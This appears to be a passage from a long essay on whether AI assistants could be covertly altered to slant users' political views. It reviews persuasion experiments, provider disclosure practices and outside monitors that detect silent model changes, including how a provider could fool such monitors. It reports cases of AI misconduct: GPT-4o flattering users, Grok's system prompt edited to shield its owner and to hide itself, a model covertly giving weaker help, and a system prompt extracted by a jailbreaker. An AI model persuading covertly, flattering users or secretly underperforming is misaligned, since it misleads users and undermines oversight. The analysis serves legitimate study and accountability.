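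Students who had the new books were closer to the government's position on officials, political institutions and markets by about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. They trusted officials more, thought bribes less necessary, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and non-governmental organizations did not change, so the books had not made them more trusting in general.

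The government also wanted pupils to feel part of one nation across ethnic groups and to care more about the environment, but the effect on identity was too small to distinguish from chance, and environmental attitudes moved slightly away from the government's aim. Students with the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but they reported about as much political activity as the others.

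Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who adopt a view because of a message, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across all their questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. They cite earlier estimates of 3 to 8% for Fox News and 4 to 5% for Serbian radio broadcasts heard in Croatia.

The old books had also come from the party, so these figures measure the effect of a revision. The effect lasted after the students left school, which they had done between one and four years before the survey, and it was about as large in the older intakes as in the youngest. PoliSciData's *Pinochet's School Curriculum Reduced Left Identification for Decades* summarizes a study of a longer period in Chile. Elsa Voytas and Pablo Argote looked at people who were in school just late enough to be taught the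 curriculum the military junta introduced after the 1973 coup, and found that it made them less likely to identify with the left for decades.

Peking University students are not typical. They had learned their textbooks better than most, which could exaggerate the effect, but they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which could hide some of it. Fewer than one in five answered the online survey. The researchers later took paper questionnaires around the dormitories to students who had ignored it, and 347 of the 446 they approached filled one in. In eight of twelve categories, the effect was in the same direction as in the online survey.

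### The same events from Wikipedia and from a chatbot

The experiment closest to a comparison between an assistant and a reference book is the one behind Dolan's report on AI summaries of history. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries for which the researchers had asked for a liberal or a conservative slant. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

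Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and the readers of the ordinary AI summaries 3.57. To judge whether a tenth of a point is a lot, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, here about 0.7 of a point. The result is known as Cohen's *d*:

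*d = (3.57 − 3.47) ÷ standard deviation ≈ 0.14*

If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.14 means a randomly chosen AI reader would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The summaries with a deliberate liberal slant produced a *d* of 0.28, and the conservative ones moved readers by 0.13 in the other direction.

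GPT-4o also tended to give other similar events a liberal framing, even when the researchers dropped the instruction to write as a historian. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending it. The experiment shows that a default slant in accurate text can change readers' opinions, and that a simple instruction to slant the text further can double the effect.

The 0.14 result is fragile, because Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the ordinary AI summaries when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Small samples could explain this. About 480 people read each kind of summary, so an even split would leave about 160 in each political group, too few to reliably detect an effect of this size. But the researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit none, and found moderate evidence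 of no effect in every group. The overall effect is roughly the average of the group effects, so it can't be real if there is no effect in any group. Either each group moved a little or the overall result is partly due to chance.

The figure of 0.14 is within the range for the Chinese textbooks, but this doesn't show that two short summaries can change minds as much as three years of lessons. The Americans answered right after reading, while the Chinese students had left school at least a year before. All four groups in this experiment read a page, and no one talked to an assistant.

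### Conversation against a single message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared talking with reading in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade the user of an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured the effect as the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

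Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Conversation moved people 2.94 points further than the message with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points further with the larger GPT-4.5 (52% more). Those figures imply that a message moved people about 7 points and a conversation 10 or slightly more.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no such advantage. They ran two experiments in May 2024, with about 1,800 Americans in each, one on immigration and the other on whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. GPT-4 tried to move each person away from their starting opinion in one of four ways:

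- a single general message;
- a single message that GPT-4 had fitted to the person's background and beliefs;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from therapy, in which it asked questions to draw out the person's own reasons for changing.

The first three methods did about equally well, and the interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected each method to work better than the one before it. The methods generally moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

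The two results conflict less than they seem to. A 41 to 52% advantage over an effect of 2.5 to 4 points would be between 1 and 2 points. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they may have missed an advantage that was proportionally as large. Their conversations were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most compared with an average of nine in the British experiments, and they used an older model and different issues.

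What the assistant said in those minutes probably matters more. To isolate the effect of conversation, Argyle and colleagues used one-sentence summaries of each text to check that the assistant made much the same arguments in every condition. But in the British experiments, a model could keep adding facts for as long as the person kept talking. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people moved by about 0.3 points for each additional fact-checkable claim. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade.

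A later experiment supports this explanation. When researchers limited an AI to replies of about 55 words and delayed each one by a minute and a half, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. The conversations had as many turns as before. Because the change cut length, speed and facts together, the experiment can't show which of them reduced the effect, but it suggests that much of the advantage comes from the amount of material and not from the exchange itself.

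The argument about books is weaker because a 200-word message is a poor stand-in for an encyclopedia article of several thousand words, let alone a textbook that a class studies for a year. Conversation may still have a practical advantage, because people who would never finish the article will chat for nine minutes and take in several hundred words.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to use many facts and found that it did not make them more persuasive on average. With GPT-4.1 it cut the effect from about 17 percentage points to 13. These figures are based on the share of people who supported the policy afterwards, so they are not comparable with points on a 100-point scale. The conversations were still more persuasive than real campaign advertising. Support for letting illegal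 immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents rose by 20 percentage points after a conversation and by 13.5 after a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Again, the conversation gave people much more material, with a median of 614 words from the chatbot. An earlier study with an older model had found no difference between AI and human advertising.

### What fitting the argument to the person adds

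An assistant that knows one user is a retired nurse and another runs a farm could argue differently with each. In the British experiments, personalizing arguments added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than 1. The methods included putting the person's own explanation of their opinion into the instructions and training models on personal data such as age, gender and party. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit, but an effect of 0.43 points would have been far too small for them to detect.

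This evidence comes from single conversations in which the assistant had only a few facts about a stranger. Two years of daily conversations may reveal which sources someone trusts and what they worry about, and an assistant could perhaps use that to persuade them more effectively. For now, there is much less evidence that assistants will persuade people by using personal knowledge of them than that they will do so by giving them many facts. Personalization may do more to hide a slant than to strengthen its effect, because users who get different answers have trouble comparing them.

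Post-training increased persuasiveness far more than added computing power did. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that were the same size and differed only in their post-training. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, while the researchers estimated that training a model with a hundred times the computing power would add only 3.19 points. They also took a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least twelve possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as the older GPT-4o.

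A provider can therefore change how persuasive its assistant is in the same training stage that sets the assistant's values, without changing the product's name. It might do so unintentionally. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

### Expert persuaders, and what was left ten months later

Governments have spread official views through teachers and party workers as well as books, and these people could answer questions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000.

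AI was more persuasive than all of the debaters. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still lost by 4.1 points, and matched the AI only when it had to write short replies at human speed.

Whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no connection with the share of its claims that were false. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. A controller could slant an assistant without using falsehoods, but users would apparently not stop one who did use them.

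In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants, and 2,782 of them rated the same statements again. Between five and ten months had passed, close to ten for most people. The effect of AI in these conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

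AI also raised far more money than professional canvassers when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The earlier British trials found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and issues, so their results can't be combined into a single curve, but together they suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. About a seventh remained after ten months, whereas a steady loss of three fifths every month would have left only about a ten-thousandth.

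Because the effects of a conversation fade, having one good conversation with each citizen is unlikely to change a country's opinions for long. This supports the prediction in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that lasting change on a large scale will stay difficult. If Burn-Murdoch is right that chatbots nudge people toward moderate positions, those nudges should fade too. By Guingrich and colleagues' definition, a belief that is gone by the following summer was never fully offloaded.

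The Chinese students retained more, or at least retained it longer, but they had also spent three years on the material and taken an exam on it. A fair comparison would need an assistant that returned to the same subject every week for three years.

### Slant that does not argue

In most of these trials, the researchers told the model to persuade. A provider that wanted to shift opinion without attracting attention would more likely give its assistant a subtle bias that came through while people used it for something else than have it lecture every user on immigration.

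*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, which Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in Science Advances in 2026, comes closer to that situation. In two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about a public question, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote. Some of them wrote with an AI that suggested ways to finish their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set up to favor one side. In one case described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the AI suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

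People who wrote with this help moved almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a scale from 1 to 5. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward it. About three quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Reading similar suggestions as fixed text shifted people's views less than writing with the AI's help.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but the warnings made no difference. A reader who learns that an encyclopedia has a party line can at least try to allow for it. These experiments give little reason to think that a label or disclaimer would let users of an assistant do the same.

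Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether a model's political slant influences the people who talk with it. Participants talked freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral model while forming opinions and making political decisions. Those who talked with a slanted model were more likely to end up leaning the same way, even if they supported the opposite party. People who knew more about AI were slightly less affected, but the link was weak.

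These results are worrying because nobody was openly trying to persuade the participants. But the setup differs from real capture in that the researchers chose a slant strong enough to measure and applied it to the same question they asked about afterwards. A provider that kept its slant mild enough to avoid complaints might have an effect closer to the tenth of a point in the Wikipedia experiment than to the half point here.

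### Multiplying a small effect by a large audience

A tenth of a point sounds like nothing, and the usual reply is that assistants have an enormous number of users. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the writing experiments, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Whether this reply works depends on what goes into the multiplication. A simple version is:

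*lasting change = users × share who meet the slant × immediate effect × share of the effect that remains*

If 5% of a million users, or 50,000 people, each had a long conversation about immigration with an assistant that tries to persuade them to support a policy, the 20-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured would produce about 10,000 new supporters immediately afterwards. If only a seventh of the effect lasts for ten months, that number drops to about 1,500. Supporting the policy would not necessarily change how they vote.

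The calculation is sound, though limited. Small effects add up if they all point the same way, as they do when a single assistant has a single slant. The effects of a thousand teachers with different opinions mostly cancel out. Small effects also matter more if a narrow margin decides the result, as in a close election, or if the result is a simple total, such as the amount of money people give to a cause.

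It matters less that persuasion fades if whoever controls the assistant only needs the effect to last until a particular date. If they slant it in the last week of a campaign, the effect has to last only a few days, and most of it might. Getting a generation to think well of the government takes an effect that lasts for years. People who rewrote history mostly wanted that lasting effect, but the evidence that assistants can change minds is stronger for the short term.

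Repetition could make up for decay. Suppose that a user has one slanted conversation a month, that each adds the same amount, and that 39% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. The total then levels off within a few months at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.39), or about 1.6 times the effect of one conversation. But if the last seventh of each effect never fades, every seven conversations add a lasting effect as large as that of one fresh conversation, and after a few years the user has moved a long way. The true effect could be anywhere between these. People can't move beyond complete agreement, and AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already leaned toward its position. Both calculations also assume that the tenth conversation on a subject works as well as the first, which seems doubtful.

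The share of people who encounter the slant is easy to overestimate from the trials, which paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. In the 2026 study, a conversation with an AI typically lasted about 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues admit that this would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Most users ask an assistant about things like recipes, spreadsheets or a letter to the landlord. Those who bring up politics may already have firm opinions, or may pick an assistant that shares them.

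An average change in opinion also doesn't show whose opinions changed. In the Wikipedia experiment, the conservative summaries had a significant effect only on people who were already conservative. Conservatives who become slightly more conservative can shift the average without changing how anyone votes.

Multiplying an uncertain effect by a large number of people doesn't make it more certain. The 1.9 points that remained after ten months could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 3.3, and an estimate for a hundred million people has the same proportional range. The effect of GPT-4o's default slant may be partly due to chance, and multiplying it by the number of users gives a larger figure without more evidence that the effect is real.

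People in the experiments heard only one case and went straight to the questionnaire, but in a campaign they would also hear from opponents, relatives and the news. If rival campaigns all use persuasive AI, much of the effect could cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would leave more power with the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

The Chinese results are a reason not to rely too much on opposing messages. Peking University students could find other views online, and all of them knew who had written their textbooks. Students who followed foreign media had different political opinions from the others, yet the new textbooks changed both groups' opinions by about the same amount. Opposing messages help only when people come across one on the same point. People will come across opposing messages about the death penalty but almost certainly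 not about a 1919 strike in Seattle, and a mild slant across thousands of such obscure subjects could go unanswered.

### Compulsion, exams and childhood

The textbooks had three advantages that an assistant lacks. Pupils had to read them, pupils needed the material for the university entrance exam, and they were teenagers, whose political attitudes may be easier to shape. The exam may have mattered less than expected, because the new books changed science pupils' opinions about as much as those of humanities pupils, even though much less depended on the science pupils' politics test. The one exception was free markets, where the effect on science pupils was not statistically significant.

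That leaves age and years of required reading, which the persuasion trials do not separate either, since they tested adults for minutes. A fourteen-year-old who does homework with an assistant every evening is much closer to the position of a Chinese pupil in 2008 than an adult who has one at work and stops using it whenever it becomes annoying. A government that wanted to repeat the Chinese curriculum's effect would have the best chance if it put a slanted assistant into schools and examined pupils on what it taught them. The evidence about textbooks would then apply fairly directly, and the assistant would not need to be more persuasive than a book.

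## Whether outsiders can tell that an assistant has been changed

Economists studying China's textbooks could count how often the word "election" appeared in the old and new books because both still existed. A parent whose child does homework with an assistant has no earlier version to compare with the current one. The parent would learn of a revision only if the provider announced it, an outsider measured it, or the answers became strange enough for people to talk about.

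Much of the case that capture becomes easier assumes that none of these things will happen.

### What providers disclose

Most providers offer their models to the public through a chatbot and to software developers through an API, an interface that connects the developers' own programs to the model. Developers can often request a snapshot, one fixed version of a model, by a dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Other names are aliases for whichever version the provider currently prefers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases over nineteen months.

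Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially affects what users get and the provider has not publicly tied it to a named version and a date. They scored nine providers on 29 questions about what each discloses, and the average was 16.4 out of 37 points. Scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22 but earned the highest percentage of the points available to it, because two questions about chatbots did not apply.

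The individual answers are more useful than the totals:

| What the provider makes public | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Changes in how an existing model behaves | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each alias leads to | 2 of 9 |
| Which exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
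| Chatbot updates, in the developers' changelog | 1 of 7 |
| Which snapshot runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to verify that the model it serves is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |

Abraham and Bucknall give the number of providers that document changes in behaviour as three in one place and four in another. Either way, changelogs are much more likely to list a new model or price than a change to a model people already use.

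OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5 under the model names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Neither name identifies a dated snapshot, so a developer who calls gpt-5-2025-08-07 cannot tell whether the results describe that model. Anthropic comes closest to solving this problem because it names the snapshot it tested. But outsiders still have to trust that its servers run that snapshot, and some of its figures come from other internal versions.

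The chatbot figures matter most for capture because most of the public uses chatbots. Seven of the nine providers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot its chatbot is running on a given day. A researcher who tests a dated snapshot through the API may therefore be testing a different snapshot from the one the public uses.

Outsiders who run their own checks may also break the provider's rules. Six of the nine providers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere bans it outright, and the other five bar customers from using the service to build competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was one of the reasons, according to press reports.

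The scorecard measures what providers publish, so a low score is not evidence that a company has tampered with anything. One person did the scoring, but a co-author then checked the evidence for each score. Meta's API was only partly open during the study, which may have lowered the company's score.

### Testing for a change from outside

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some APIs report the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Changing a model's weights usually shifts these probabilities at least slightly on any subject, so a tester can check for a change without guessing which subject the provider meant to change.

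Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a cheap monitor on this principle. Their program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the logarithms of the reported probabilities. It does this repeatedly, because the numbers wobble even if nobody has changed the model. The provider's computers process many users' requests together and on different chips, which slightly alters the arithmetic. The program then compares an earlier batch of replies with a later one:

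*shift = average over all tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |*

Suppose the probability of replying "It" halves from 50% to 25%, and the probability of replying "The" doubles from 10% to 20%. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the logarithm of each probability has changed by 0.69, and the shift is 0.69.

To check whether the shift is more than random variation, the tester mixes the two batches, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the shift for each split. If hardly any random split produces a shift as large as the original one, something has probably changed.

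In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues tested a monitor that sends a model the letter "x". They made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models by training them slightly further, deleting some weights or adding random noise. The monitor could detect a single step of further training, and it scored an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 92% of the time. Asking the models 100 algebra questions worked nearly as well, at 88%, but hourly checks would cost $332 a year in fees, compared with 14 cents for sending "x".

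However, most APIs do not report probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 endpoints (addresses where a program can reach a particular model on a particular company's servers), and only 23% returned probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from the text of its replies alone. Developers can usually turn the randomness in a model's replies down to zero, after which it mostly gives the same reply to the same prompt. But on a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied in probability that the reply still varies. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same one every time. The researchers found such prompts for about three quarters of the 131 endpoints they tried.

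A third method is meant for people who buy access through a reseller and may pay for an expensive model but receive a cheap one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the researchers compare the reseller's answers with those from a trusted source. An audit of 250 requests costs less than five cents and usually detects a complete swap. The method requires a trustworthy copy of the original model, which users of a provider's own chatbot do not have.

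### What four months of tracking found

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues ran their monitor every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints belonging to ten companies. They counted a change only if the shift was above 1.0 and at least twelve standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. A shift of 1.0 means the reported probabilities have moved by a factor of about 2.7, so the halving and doubling in the example above would not have counted. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

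Of the 37 changes, 34 were to open-weight models. Developers could keep their own unchanged copies of these models, but many use a copy on a hosting company's servers, and the host can alter that copy or the software that runs it. Chauvin and colleagues conclude that undisclosed changes are widespread even for open models.

The figure of 34 is less striking than it looks, because most of the endpoints served open models. OpenAI and xAI, which serve their own models, had 33 endpoints between them. The monitor observed these for a combined 9.7 years and found one change, to xAI's Grok 4. It found the other 36 changes in a combined 33.1 years of observation at the remaining eight companies. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly seem to have got the stability they paid for. But this result doesn't cover ChatGPT, which could have changed every week during those months.

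The researchers asked some of the companies about suspected changes they had found early on. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The text-only method gave similar results, flagging 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One flag matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a host that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. Two more may reflect similar swaps at other hosts, and the remaining five have no known explanation.

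None of these methods shows what a change means. A provider that had trained its model to favour a political party could get the same test result as one that had installed new chips. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, a minor change to the instructions or settings was enough to make the same model fail their test. Such failures are a nuisance for someone trying to catch a dishonest reseller. Someone worried about capture would want to know that the instructions had changed, but would still have to work out what the new ones were.

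If a monitor raises no alarm, that is also only weak evidence that the assistant hasn't changed. A filter that acts only on questions about one politician would probably not affect the reply to "x". A provider could also learn to recognize the monitor's queries and answer them with the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation would be worse if someone found out. Monitors can also lose the access they need. Within an hour on 24 September 2025, the minimum reply from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, rose to 16 tokens, which made one-token checks there impossible. The change may have been unrelated to monitoring, and OpenAI's own API still allowed one-token checks.

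Chatbots are harder to monitor than APIs because they do not normally report probabilities or let users turn off the randomness, and because a user's earlier conversations may affect the reply. A tester could still ask a chatbot to pick a colour 250 times, but the cheapest and most sensitive methods work only through an API, which most people never use.

### Changes that users caught

People have still caught several changes to chatbots without using statistics. In February 2025, users of X found a new sentence in Grok's system prompt, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI removed the sentence after people pointed it out, according to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for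 approval. He said that the system was working as it should and that he was glad users could read the prompt. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) notes that the prompt also told Grok never to display the prompt, so users may have been able to read it partly by luck.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Someone who asked about a baseball player's salary got a discussion of attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that this went on for several hours before it stopped and many of the replies were deleted. More than a day later, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who.

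On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

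These changes were easy to notice for different reasons. The February edit was a plain sentence that named the company's owner. In May, Grok's replies had nothing to do with the questions, and because Grok posts on X, people could see that strangers were getting the same odd answers. The GPT-4o update changed the tone of ordinary conversations within two days, and users could remember how ChatGPT had talked the week before. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a tiny fraction of them would produce many complaints.

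The GPT-4o case gives some support to the view that a large audience makes capture harder. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within a weekend, the public exposed the flattery that OpenAI's own process had let through. But the trial users had mostly given the same model good marks, and users notice a change more readily when they don't like it.

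It is also easier to notice that an assistant has changed than to find out what changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked ChatGPT into revealing its system prompt before and after OpenAI withdrew the update. He compared the two versions to find the cause of the flattery. But OpenAI attributes the flattery to training, in particular a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had edited the prompt on the Sunday to reduce the problem, so Pliny may have been looking at part of the fix.

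Users also cannot rely on an assistant's own account of what happened. In May, Grok told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that someone had changed its prompt and showed her what it presented as the new text. xAI later confirmed that someone had changed the prompt, but Platformer warned that Grok could have invented the text, since chatbots make things up.

### Whether the known cases are typical

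A list of changes that users caught leaves out the ones they missed, so it can't show how good users are at catching changes. The three best-known cases were all sudden and crude, and two of them affected answers on all kinds of subjects. Someone who had read about these cases and wanted to slant an assistant would know what to avoid. Platformer expects later interventions to be more subtle, relevant and personalized.

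A less famous change to Grok may be closer to what a careful controller would do. When The Decoder asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Grok used to name Trump and Musk. In April 2025 it began to reply that the largest source was hard to identify. It kept giving this answer when the question was rephrased or followed up, and two versions of the model gave it. The Decoder took this as a sign that the model had been deliberately modified, but nobody at xAI seems to have confirmed it. The change was noticed because a journalist had asked the same question before and remembered the answer. A user who first asked in April would have seen only a cautious answer to a difficult question.

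Bugs in Anthropic's Claude suggest how long a less obvious change can go unnoticed. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made the model's answers worse. Complaints at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, as Chauvin and colleagues note in a later study, yet they went undetected for weeks. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

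Something similar happened the next spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes. Anthropic had told users about one of them, a lower default for how long the model reasons before answering. The second was a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions from 26 March until the company fixed it on 10 April. The third was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing any harm, and found a 3% drop on one test only after users complained and it ran a wider set of tests.

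Bugs are probably easier to notice than bias. A programmer whose code stops working has a reason to complain and evidence of the fault, but a reader who gets a fluent, accurate and slightly one-sided summary has neither. If faults that affected paying experts took days or weeks to establish, a slight bias in answers about history could go undetected for much longer.

Users also suspect changes that did not happen, which makes it easier for a company to dismiss a justified complaint. One Claude Code user sent Anthropic a detailed analysis linking the drop in quality to an update that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) replied that the update had changed only what appeared on the screen. If he was right, the user had detected a real decline but blamed the wrong change. Outsiders could not verify his explanation without the company's help.

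Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to give weaker help with requests about building frontier AI systems without telling users. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Critics learned of the restriction within hours from a paragraph in the system card, the 319-page document of safety disclosures that came with the model. Anthropic apologized the next day and said it would make the restriction visible.

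Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the passage in which Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its model would "not be visible to the user". Critics knew about the safeguards because Anthropic had disclosed them. Without that disclosure, a developer who got a poor answer would most likely have blamed the model or the question. Another company might conclude from the outcry that it should not restrict its model secretly, or that it should not disclose the restrictions.

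Two rough figures indicate how many changes attract little attention. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and only the flattering one caused a scandal of that size. Of the eight changes that the text-only monitor flagged, the researchers could firmly match just one to an announcement. Together these figures suggest that the famous cases are a small and unusually conspicuous share of all changes, though neither figure shows intent and most of the changes may have been harmless.

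### Edit histories and content hashes

An online encyclopedia could change its articles as quietly as a developer could change an assistant. Wikipedia mostly can't, because every article has a public history page that lists each edit with its date, the account that made it and often a short explanation. Readers can compare any two versions, and administrators who hide an old version normally leave a visible gap in the list.

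A public edit history is useful even if hardly anyone reads it at the time. In 2007 Virgil Griffith, then a graduate student, matched the network addresses behind anonymous Wikipedia edits to the organizations that owned them. He found that someone on the network of Diebold, a maker of voting machines, had deleted criticism of the company. Wikipedia keeps the old and new versions of an article on the same website, whereas the owner of a Soviet encyclopedia had to find a different copy to discover that a biography had changed.

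A provider could publish changes to the parts of an assistant that consist of text. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site that shows each change line by line. Outsiders would still have to trust that the published prompt was the one in use. Abraham and Bucknall want providers to log every change to prompts, filters, search and routing within a fixed period, and to repeat their safety tests if a model's abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount. Their numerical thresholds are only examples, and they warn that a company could keep its model's answers steady on the test questions while letting them change on others.

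An edit history would work less well for weights, because nobody could interpret the changed numbers. But a provider can let people check whether two versions are identical by using a content hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the file gives a completely different string, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical.

Replicate, a company that hosts other people's models, identifies each version by its hash and keeps old versions available. A researcher who notes the hash during an audit can test exactly the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host that offers this. Customers still rely on Replicate to run the version it names. A hash also covers only the data it is computed from, so a host could put a new filter in front of the model without changing the hash.

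Providers have some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing the details of a filter helps people get around it, and a company that adjusts its product every few days may not want to explain each change. These reasons do not apply to a hash of the model, which reveals only whether the model has changed. They hardly apply to a dated notice of which snapshot runs the chatbot, since a provider could publish one without revealing its prompts.

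## What can be compared when every reader gets a different answer

Outsiders could learn from a hash or a dated notice that a provider had changed its assistant, but they would still have to compare old answers with new ones to find out what the change did. This takes statistics, and someone has to start collecting answers before the change, whereas comparing two editions of a book is clerical work that anyone can do years later.

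### Line comparison and sampling

A person or a program can compare two editions of a book by lining up the texts and marking every passage that appears in only one of them. Two people who do this carefully will get the same list, and neither has to guess what the publisher wanted to hide. Someone who had never heard of Beria would still find that pages 21 to 24 of Volume V came in two versions, just as they would find a corrected date in an article on beetles.

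Comparing editions line by line is less useful when a publisher rewrites the whole book, because nearly every line differs. Counting words helps in that case, as it did with China's politics textbooks. Somebody has to think of the right word to count, but they can do that ten years later if both editions still exist.

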